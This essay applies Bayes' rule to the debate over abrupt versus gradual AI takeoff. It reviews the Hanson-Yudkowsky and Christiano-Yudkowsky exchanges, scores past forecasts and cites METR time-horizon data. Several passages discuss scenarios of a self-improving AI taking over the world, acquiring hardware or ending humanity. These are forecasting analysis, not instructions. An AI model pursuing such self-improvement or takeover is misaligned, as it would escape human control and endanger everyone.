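# How much years of gradual AI progress should lower credence in an abrupt takeoff

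## What is the dispute, and how does evidence change a credence?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and how much AI would already have changed the economy when it began. An abrupt takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, hard takeoff or FOOM, lasts hours to months, and AI has little large-scale effect on the economy before it starts. A gradual takeoff, often called slow, soft or continuous, spreads over years, and weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist.

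AI has improved gradually for years, and critics of the abrupt takeoff view argue that this should make people less confident in it. Some defenders answer that they always expected progress to be gradual until the takeoff began. Judging between them requires a fairly exact statement of both views and a rule for how an observation should change a belief.

### Two pictures of takeoff

The abrupt view owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2008 he argued about it with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects these posts and a live debate from 2011. In 2011 Yudkowsky described his picture as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted was not his own. In this scenario, a small team of programmers uses some deep new insights to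 build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The new version is a better programmer than the old one, so it can make further improvements. Hanson summarised the claim as an AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his view. He allowed some number of years to bring the AI up to a critical point, and he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rapid self-improvement, or "FOOM", lasted two years.

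The story of an abrupt takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods that produce AI, so that each gain speeds the next. The mathematician I. J. Good had described such a loop earlier and called its result an intelligence explosion. On Yudkowsky's account, self-improvement begins to sustain itself once AI reaches a threshold level of ability. Some writers call this threshold "criticality", by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor of a chain reaction is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), remarks that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different behaviour. A reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons will have died out after ten thousand generations at 0.999,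 but will have about 22 million neutrons at 1.001. Someone who raised the factor in small equal steps would see very little reaction for a long time and then a very large one.

He also cites a precedent from biology. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second change led to mathematics and spaceships. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, shares his general outlook and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's thesis is that life on Earth ends if today's companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. This is a claim about the outcome, so a person could accept it and still expect a gradual takeoff.

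Hanson drew his picture of the gradual view from economic history. Gears made steam engines possible, steam engines made railways possible, and the world changed over some decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. He doubted the self-improvement loop on similar grounds. A model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce infinite growth, but in real economies dozens of factors develop together, and total growth is usually steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

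Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since become the main advocate of this side. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. In this picture of self-improvement, quite unlike the basement one, AI does one per cent of AI research, later five per cent, later half, and research speeds up at every stage. By the time the last human contribution drops out, it is too small for its loss to make much difference.

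Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, but they disagree about how long the interval between them will be. Christiano expects it to be long enough for mediocre systems to change the economy. Yudkowsky replies that the corresponding interval in human history, about 10,000 years, is very short on the evolutionary scale, and that in AI it might be a month. They disagree similarly about the chimpanzees. Christiano says evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years, whereas companies will be looking hard for anything that makes AI more useful. Yudkowsky accepts that this should change the curve somewhat, but not that it guarantees a long period of machines that are nearly human and nearly as useful.

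Neither side is certain of its position. According to Alexander, even Christiano, the chief advocate of a gradual takeoff, gives an abrupt one a probability of about one third.

### Gradual progress, gradual takeoff and steep curves

Gradual progress here means the step-by-step improvement in AI that people have observed before any takeoff, while a gradual takeoff is a forecast about a later period. Gradual progress could still be followed by an abrupt takeoff, and the participants in the debate knew this early. When Hanson, who rejected the abrupt view, introduced the topic in 2011, he described that view's hypothesis as a century of relatively steady change, perhaps more steady change for a while, and then a sudden dramatic event. Alexander writes more bluntly that Christiano believes everything will grow at a nice steady rate, that Yudkowsky believes the same "until we suddenly die", and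 that the two worlds look alike until then.

A smooth curve can also be steep. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), which describes a forecasting model by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, in that points a millimetre apart differ little in height, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Davidson forecasts a similarly continuous but steep rise, with AI going from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and reaching significantly superhuman ability within another year. People call this a "slow takeoff", a label Davidson dislikes. In one respect the label is backwards, because a takeoff that begins early and builds up has more capable AI at every date before the end than an abrupt one.

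Steepness also affects what people notice at the time. To illustrate Yudkowsky's position, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognisable within a year.

Whether a takeoff counts as abrupt therefore depends a lot on what is being measured. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. AI's part can grow smoothly for years and remain too small to matter in the total until shortly before it dominates. Output would then rise suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually, and this might fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within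 a single year. Neither this scenario nor Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM fits either of the definitions above very well.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability. The credence a person holds before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the credence she should hold afterwards. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on abrupt takeoff are the credence in abrupt takeoff divided by the credence in gradual takeoff. The rule then has two lines:

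Bayes factor = (probability of the evidence if takeoff will be gradual) ÷ (probability of the evidence if takeoff will be abrupt)

New odds on abrupt takeoff = old odds on abrupt takeoff ÷ Bayes factor

The two probabilities in the first line are the likelihoods. The Bayes factor has the gradual view's likelihood in the numerator, so a value above 1 is evidence against abrupt takeoff and a value below 1 is evidence for it.

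Suppose someone has a prior of 60% on abrupt takeoff and 40% on gradual takeoff, ignoring other possibilities for simplicity. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. Her odds on abrupt takeoff are 60 to 40, or 1.5. She then sees several years of gradual progress, which she judges had a probability of 0.5 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.8 if it will be gradual. The Bayes factor in favor of gradual takeoff is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so her odds on abrupt takeoff fall to 1.5 ÷ 1.6 = 0.94, or a credence of about 48%.

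Counting worlds gives the same answer. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 60 are heading for an abrupt takeoff, and 30 of those have years of gradual progress first. The other 40 are heading for a gradual takeoff, and 32 of those have them too. She lives in one of the 62 worlds with years of gradual progress, and 30 of those 62, or 48%, are heading for an abrupt takeoff.

Her final credence depends a good deal on her starting one. The same factor of 1.6 lowers a credence of 90% to 85% and a credence of 20% to 14%. People with very different priors can still agree on the factor, so debating it is often more useful than debating the priors.

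### Why "consistent with my view" settles little

A defender of the abrupt view who says that it is consistent with gradual progress has claimed only that the likelihood of gradual progress under that view is not close to zero. In the example that likelihood was 0.5, and credence in an abrupt takeoff still fell by twelve points because gradual progress was more probable under the rival hypothesis. A critic can make the opposite mistake by counting gradual progress as evidence for a gradual takeoff merely because believers in a gradual takeoff expected it. If believers in an abrupt takeoff expected it equally, with a likelihood of 0.8 under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is 1 and nobody's credence should change. Evidence is diagnostic when its Bayes factor is far from 1, in either direction.

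The conclusion therefore depends on where the 0.5 came from. The LessWrong essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that to give a likelihood, a person must be able to "mentally inhabit" a world in which the hypothesis is true, in enough mechanical detail to work out what else would be true there. This is easy for a bent coin or a sick patient, because everyone is familiar with such things, but very hard for someone else's theory of how machines come to outthink people. The essay suggests that even the people who proposed the competing theories often cannot do this for each other's theories.

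The abrupt view shows why the detail matters, since "takeoff will be abrupt" covers more than one hypothesis. Perhaps AI improves smoothly until it reaches the threshold. Or perhaps it advances by discrete discoveries throughout, with the threshold as the largest of them. Gradual progress is about as likely on the smooth version as on the gradual view, say 0.8, and much less likely on the version with jumps, say 0.3. Let the person in the example divide her 60% so that 24 points go to the smooth version and 36 to the other. Her overall likelihood for abrupt takeoff is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, exactly as before, and the update looks like this:

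| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of gradual progress | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeoff, smooth progress up to the threshold | 24% | 0.8 | 31% |
| Abrupt takeoff, jumps throughout | 36% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Gradual takeoff | 40% | 0.8 | 52% |

Abrupt takeoff as a whole drops from 60% to 48%, while the smooth version of it rises from 24% to 31%. A critic who says the evidence hurt the abrupt view and a defender who says it did no harm to *his* abrupt view can both be right. They have different rows of the table in mind. (Had she seen jumps instead, the same numbers would have obliged her to raise her credence in abrupt takeoff.)

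Stating the hypotheses carefully also guards against counting one observation many times. Bayes factors multiply only when the observations are independent within each hypothesis. If the person in the example treated seven years of gradual progress as separate pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 1.6, the combined factor would be about 27 and her credence would fall from 60% to 5%. Whether that is legitimate depends on what the abrupt view implies about the seventh year given the first six. The smooth version implies more gradual progress, so the later years add next to nothing. Similarly, the LessWrong essay argues that someone whose theory of AI made the language model GPT-4 a surprise should lower their credence in that theory once, but not again each time a new paper shows another way of steering such models.

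Hindsight is a further difficulty, because anyone who assigns these likelihoods today already knows how the years went. To choose 0.5 rather than 0.3 or 0.8, she has to reconstruct what she would have expected of an abrupt-takeoff world before seeing the evidence, and it is easy to misremember having expected what happened. A footnote to the essay grants that theories which only explain the past can suffer from this, but suggests that it is often not a problem with theories of AI development, because people do not even agree on how to describe past events. But someone who is free to choose the description of the past has even more room to choose a convenient likelihood. The best available check is what each side wrote down in advance.

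## What did each view predict for the years before takeoff?

The record effectively starts with the 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. They argue for more than 700 pages, mostly about what would happen once an AI began to improve itself and whether one project could then outrun the rest of the world. They mention only in passing what people would see before then. Later documents are more specific. Christiano published a test for a gradual takeoff in 2018, and in September 2021 he and Yudkowsky tried to find near-term forecasts on which they disagreed.

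### The debate of 2008–2013

Yudkowsky did predict the speed of the takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate by the blogger 1a3orn, quotes a passage in which he expects a fast, local increase in capability. By "fast" he meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and by "local" he meant that one AI would pull away from the rest of the world. That AI would be far smarter than anything else around, and could soon deliver technologies that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. Weeks or hours is a much narrower claim than the two-year FOOM that he elsewhere said his argument could allow, and neither figure concerns the years before takeoff.

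Yudkowsky came closest to that subject in the 2011 live debate. Several people around his institute, including its president Michael Vassar and its major donor Peter Thiel, thought it was obviously wrong that technological change had been accelerating at all. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion on this and didn't think he needed one, because any form of technological progress would eventually lead to AI. On that occasion, at least, his abrupt view required only that technology progress before takeoff, at whatever rate.

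He did guess that about ten more insights were needed, counting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight. He thought the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. I would have expected him to conclude that ten big discoveries arriving one at a time would make for a bumpy curve, but he did not.

He also did not expect AI projects to build much on one another. He compared the projects of the time to species, which do not exchange genes with other species, because each project wrote its own code and used little of what the others had learned.

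Hanson expected AI to improve gradually, through the accumulated work of many people. He compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because it holds so many people doing so many specific things. A planner could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. Likewise, a machine in a basement would need most of the knowledge people already have, and he did not see how it could rediscover all that alone. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. A self-improving project could hardly hope for a better start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He gave the basement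 scenario a small probability, though large enough that he was glad somebody was working on it.

### Scoring the debate

1a3orn tried to make the comparison fair by scoring only this debate. That left less room to pick flattering or embarrassing predictions from two long careers, and it let each man serve as a baseline for the other. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had appeared since 2008, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once, and asked whether the following years would have surprised a believer in Hanson or a believer in Yudkowsky more. This is roughly a comparison of likelihoods without numbers.

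1a3orn judged Yudkowsky right on two of the claims that were easy to judge. One concerned Cyc, a project to write down knowledge of the world by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson thought Cyc's size and scope impressive and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought most of it was empty, and proposed replacing the English names in such a system with random symbols to see what it could still do. Modern language models need nothing from Cyc and far surpass it, and Hanson had already partly conceded by 2011. The other claim concerned whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought it slightly more likely than not to arrive before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first. 1a3orn gives Yudkowsky only slight credit for this because both men gave very wide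 ranges of dates.

Hanson's predictions were better on three points. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two systems with the same design would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language" if each formed its own concept of an apple. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many styles and then converge, which makes sharing easier. By 2023 AI had largely converged on one kind of neural network, the Transformer. Engineers routinely reused a network trained for one job in another, and could merge two variants of an image generator by averaging the numbers that training had set in each. Yudkowsky had also expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, but a better Transformer helps with speech, images and text.

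The dispute that bears most on takeoff was over whether AI progress depends more on algorithms or computing power. Yudkowsky consistently put algorithms first. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn thinks this nearly describes what followed. The deep-learning boom dates from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that mattered because training it on graphics chips allowed it to be much larger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. If computing power is what separates weak AI from strong AI, an AI in a basement has to buy or steal a great deal of hardware before it can take off, which takes time and attracts notice.

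Two further disputes were harder to judge. Hanson thought that the accumulated content of human civilisation mattered enormously, while Yudkowsky thought that the right architecture could skip much of it. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games. But language models such as GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, and 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point if these models turn out to matter more than game-playing programs. The other dispute was over how many insights advanced AI would require. 1a3orn sided with Hanson, who expected many, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3.

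1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Calling it a draw requires weighting Cyc very heavily.

This verdict is only indirect evidence about takeoff. The results on Cyc and brain emulation are some evidence about who understood AI better, but almost none about whether a takeoff will last weeks or years. The claims about sharing and computing power are more relevant, because they were among Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that one small project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. None of the claims concerned the smoothness of progress. A reader could lower her credence in abrupt takeoff because some of the arguments for it failed, but she would need separate grounds for updating on gradual progress itself.

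Several people objected to the scoring. One reviewer drew a harsher conclusion than 1a3orn, that a prediction may always have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if serious people still dispute its outcome after the time for judging it has passed. Another valued the exercise but thought 1a3orn had misread the current evidence at several points. A commenter questioned the judgment about insights, because the Transformer's key idea was very simple and GPT-4, as far as the commenter could tell, differed from GPT-3 mainly in using far more computing power and the engineering to support it. 1a3orn conceded some confusion here and suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been confused too. "Improvement will be incremental", "many people will contribute" and "the final design will be elegant" are different predictions, and Yudkowsky does better on the third than on the other two.

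One can also defend Yudkowsky's position on sharing by reading it literally, since he was writing about AIs that trade with each other. 1a3orn acknowledged that the systems of 2023 were not agent-like enough to do this, but judged Hanson right because people were moving the content around. On computing power, Yudkowsky has since said that recent results depend on huge computation because of researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, and nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run a human-level mind. But forecasting the years before takeoff requires predicting what actual researchers will do, and Yudkowsky's 2008 position would have led to badly wrong predictions about that.

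### Christiano's test

Christiano's 2018 essay defined slow takeoff in a way that data could in principle test, which the earlier debate had not done. Under this definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and similarly over eight years before it does so over two. The intervals can't overlap, because output would also double over any four years that included a one-year doubling, making the test trivial.

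A doubling over four years means growth of about 19% a year, and a doubling over eight years means about 9%. Christiano put actual growth at 3–4% a year in 2021, which doubles output in roughly two decades. His test therefore requires an unprecedented economic boom followed by an even larger one. He expected AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year to come years before AI that could raise it to 100%. He also expected strange things to be happening throughout the economy by the time anyone built incredibly powerful AI.

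Christiano's use of "slow" differs from an older one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares his test with the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a running commentary that opens the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted the test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. On that reading, he thought it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come first. He rejected Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. He wrote that the effects may come sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but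 that date is not fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later calendar date.

A four-year doubling would decide the test in Christiano's favour, perhaps years before the strongest AI existed, but nothing could decide it in Yudkowsky's favour until the takeoff happened, by which time, on his view, everyone would be dead. Both men saw this, so they looked for earlier signs.

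### What they expected in 2021

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody died. He thought regulators and other institutions slow the economy's adoption of improvements. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it. He saw the same problem with houses and aeroplanes. He thought only an AI strong enough to get around the institutions would move output off its trend, and that such an AI would be strong enough to end the world. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and data centres left plenty of room for growth, and that it was improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this was possible under his model but would sound much more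 like Christiano's forecast coming true.

They differed almost as sharply about money. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected these sums to rise to trillions before the most powerful systems arrived, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In the same conversation, though, he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research while the decisive system emerged elsewhere as a weird prototype, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had emerged outside the main spending on transport. The next day he wrote that the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general ability of a human mind, might even run through the heavily funded research, though he found this harder to imagine. Trillions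 in investment would therefore count heavily against his view as he first stated it, but much less against it as he later qualified it.

Revenue forecasts were similarly uneven. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by absorbing existing spending on technology research. He then asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised. He could picture self-driving cars, a much better version of Codex (OpenAI's programming model, then new) and AI companions that had become a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic. This was his most detailed picture of a long run-up to AGI, and it included substantial commercial success.

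Christiano and Yudkowsky's best chance of a bet was on Codex. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out crappy and improve in small steps. He expected income from Codex to quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought that Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level and that "various jumps in its capability" would follow. But he said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. They discussed a bet that Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier, but they did not settle on terms.

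Christiano made a bolder prediction about ability, that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He said Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. Christiano guessed that once AI output in a field matched human output, AI would take about a year to double its impact, while a believer in abrupt takeoff might guess weeks. Later doublings would be faster. If AI doubled the pace of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

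Yudkowsky did not propose a different curve for AI progress. When Christiano asked whether one could measure its speed, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew what to measure, though he had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a fixed task requires, or how Go ratings rise with time and research spending. Yudkowsky said he had no strong predictions about these measures. He added that even the technology that ends the world might begin without a big jump in performance on existing tasks.

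Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed only slightly about computing power. Christiano predicted that competitors would erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost the same bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%, and a commentator who reread the conversation in 2025 thought he had been wrong again. Yudkowsky made no counterprediction. The error is stronger evidence about Christiano's judgment of one company than about his view of takeoff, although he based the prediction on a general belief that large leads do not last in a field where everyone is investing.

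### "The Eliezer side of Eliezer"

Christiano said that, so far as Yudkowsky's views made predictions about 2015–2020, they seemed much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky answered that, on an axis running from Hanson to him, those years had gone further in his direction than he had expected. He noted that this was a way of having been wrong. His examples were AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano later told him that anyone who claims that events surprised others ought to say in advance what he expects.

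In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, which hinted that one architecture could cover many domains. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought each domain would need its own training, and GPT-3 then turned out simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued.

1a3orn searched the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The volume does contain a related claim, that an AI with human-like performance in one demanding job, such as biological research, would need a whole mind behind it and could learn many other jobs. That claim is about the breadth of human-level AI, and does not predict that a simple architecture will do many things moderately well long before then. Yudkowsky's memory has some basis, since he argued in the 2011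 debate that the brain's design is simpler than it looks and that a few insights would suffice, and 1a3orn allows that the general mood of the text favours him. He may also have made the argument elsewhere. But crediting the abrupt view for GPT-3 requires a forecast made before GPT-3, and this one is not in the volume where Yudkowsky remembered it.

If simple designs produced broad ability, that would support a claim about generality. It might make an abrupt takeoff more plausible, but such systems can also improve smoothly for years.

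### From the village idiot to Einstein

In September 2025 the debate turned to a chart from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. It places a village idiot and Einstein very close together on a line of intelligence, with the chimpanzee well below them and a lot of empty space above. Yudkowsky argues in the essay that the two men's brains differ by at most minor tweaks. The chart has no units. One can read it as a claim about how many kinds of mind are possible, or as a claim that AI would cross the gap between the two men in hours or days.

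An X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that his peers had seldom offered clear bets against him, and that he had won the one they offered on this subject, about AI at the mathematics olympiad. He also put the distance at about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

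Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responded that he had long regarded the chart as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being "super wrong" about how AI would go. As far as he knew, they had failed to address the error publicly, even as it became more obvious over eight years. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant. Scholl had understood the essay to argue that the differences among familiar minds tell us little about how large differences can be, and he thought nothing in the past eight years had counted against that.

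Shlegeris partly backed down, saying that he had been sloppy and had unreasonably taken Yudkowsky to be admitting an error about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. He agreed with the essay's main point and wished only that it had been clearer. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris need not take anything back, because he *had* meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. So Yudkowsky did concede an error about duration, which is the reading of the chart that matters for takeoff.

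Scholl's larger objection was that the old debates, as he remembered them, were about the rate of progress once AI was much more advanced than anything that exists. Christiano's own test was a four-year doubling of world output, which had not happened, and AI had not yet had even a discernible effect on output. Takeoff in that sense had not begun, so there had been little chance to observe whether it would be slow. Another participant replied that it had begun in a form nobody modelled, with systems that fall short of AGI but are better than most people in some areas and already speed up programming and mathematics. Scholl answered that Christiano had expected powerful AI to arrive in a world AI had already transformed, which plainly had not happened. Anyone who thinks takeoff is under way, or will come within a few years, should therefore expect the kind Christiano would call fast.

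Scholl is right that nobody has yet observed a gradual takeoff, but the years before takeoff can still provide evidence if the two sides gave different probabilities to what happened in them, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did on investment and on the human range. The lack of a gradual takeoff so far also counts against the gradual view, a point its critics tend to overlook. Each year in which AI grows more capable while output stays on trend leaves less time for a four-year doubling of output before the strongest systems arrive. This matters little if those systems are decades away and a lot if they are two years away.

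Other participants disputed what people had believed. One who had worked at MIRI remembered the claim as being that, within days, weeks or months, AI would go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity, and thought that many forecasts from people around MIRI made sense only under that strong version. A defender of the chart answered that language models learn by imitating human writing, so they reach roughly human level quickly and then slow down because good examples of genius are scarce. He still expected something like the chart to happen with real AGI. His opponent replied that measured performance had not slowed after the early models, and that the length of task models could complete was rising smoothly and, if anything, faster than before.

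### Who expected gradual progress beforehand?

Whether the abrupt view predicted gradual progress depends on the kind of progress. It did predict gradual economic change. In 2011 Hanson, who was arguing against the abrupt view, attributed to it a long period of steady change, and in 2021 Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay on trend until the end. AI had barely affected the economy by 2025, which matches his forecast.

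Yudkowsky allowed that AI abilities might improve gradually before takeoff, but he didn't predict it. In 2011 his view required only some kind of progress beforehand, and in 2021 he granted that some step of the process is always continuous. But in the same conversation he expected jumps from Codex, and he counted the surprises of 2015–2020 as evidence for his view. The clearest early statement that smooth curves are compatible with an abrupt takeoff comes from a commentator, Alexander, who summarised Yudkowsky in 2022 as believing in steady growth until disaster.

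Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would pass slowly through the human range. Yudkowsky did not, and in 2025 he accepted that he had underestimated how long it would take. The explanation that imitating human writing caused the delay, and that later systems will still take off abruptly, appeared in that exchange after the delay had become visible. It may be correct, but the fact that a later version of the abrupt view can fit the delay is not a reason to treat the 2008 version as having made it as probable as the gradual view did. The 2008 version can fairly be given a high likelihood for flat economic growth, a lower one for smooth capability curves, and a still lower one for AI spending years between the level of the village idiot and that of Einstein.

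The table shows what each of the three wrote before the outcome was known. Hanson's entries draw on the 2008–2013 debate. "No forecast scored" means that 1a3orn found nothing on the subject to judge in his review.

| Before takeoff | Yudkowsky (abrupt) | Hanson (gradual) | Christiano (gradual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | On trend until the end | Long steady growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
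| Investment | Trillions "pretty darn prohibited", then allowed as possible | No forecast scored | From tens of billions of dollars a year to trillions |
| Revenue | Limited by regulation; a hundred-billion-dollar industry conceivable by about 2031 | No forecast scored | Hundreds of billions easily, later trillions; Codex income doubling yearly |
| Benchmark curves | No curve given; jumps expected from Codex | No curve given; many small improvements and few large ones | Smooth gains with scale and research effort |
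| Compute | In 2008, much less important than algorithms | A main source of progress, along with accumulated content | Rising spending, with falling prices as Nvidia's markup erodes |
| Spread of abilities | Broad but shallow skills where data are plentiful, then general ability that covers many fields at once | Quick progress in narrow tools; broad ability only with a vast stock of content | Gradual gains in each field |
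| Passage through the human range | Very short, on the 2008 chart | No forecast scored | Slow on many tasks |

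## Has AI progress since 2019 been gradual?

The bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed over Codex would have depended on whether a curve looked smooth or jumpy, and judging that requires a unit for the size of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project kept expanding until 2020, measures jumps in years. A discontinuity is a jump well above a measure's earlier trend, and its size is how many years earlier the measure reached its new level than it would have on that trend. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later somebody builds a machine that takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken a century, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

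AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would include the new point. That judgment is subjective, and it rules out most of the candidates. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 trends and of at least a century in 15, but only ten events in history produced a jump that was both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapon. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, weight for weight, and in 1945 they became about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

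Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain a large robust jump. This is an upper bound on the frequency of such jumps, because the researchers chose technologies that looked likely to have them. The LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies. The essay's guess is that a third of those would survive closer study, which gives 4 in 50, and it suggests that even this may be too high. On either count, most technologies improve without a large jump, so a smooth record on any one measure should not surprise people much, whatever they think about takeoff.

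In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of the two AI trends studied. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition results, though there were just two years of results to compare it with. Both trends mostly predate the language models that now dominate the field, as does AlphaGo Zero (2017).

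### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely discussed record of progress since 2019. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

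success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

On this measure OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. GPT-4 reached about three and a half minutes in 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it compared the doubling times of the horizon under the old suite and the new one:

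| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

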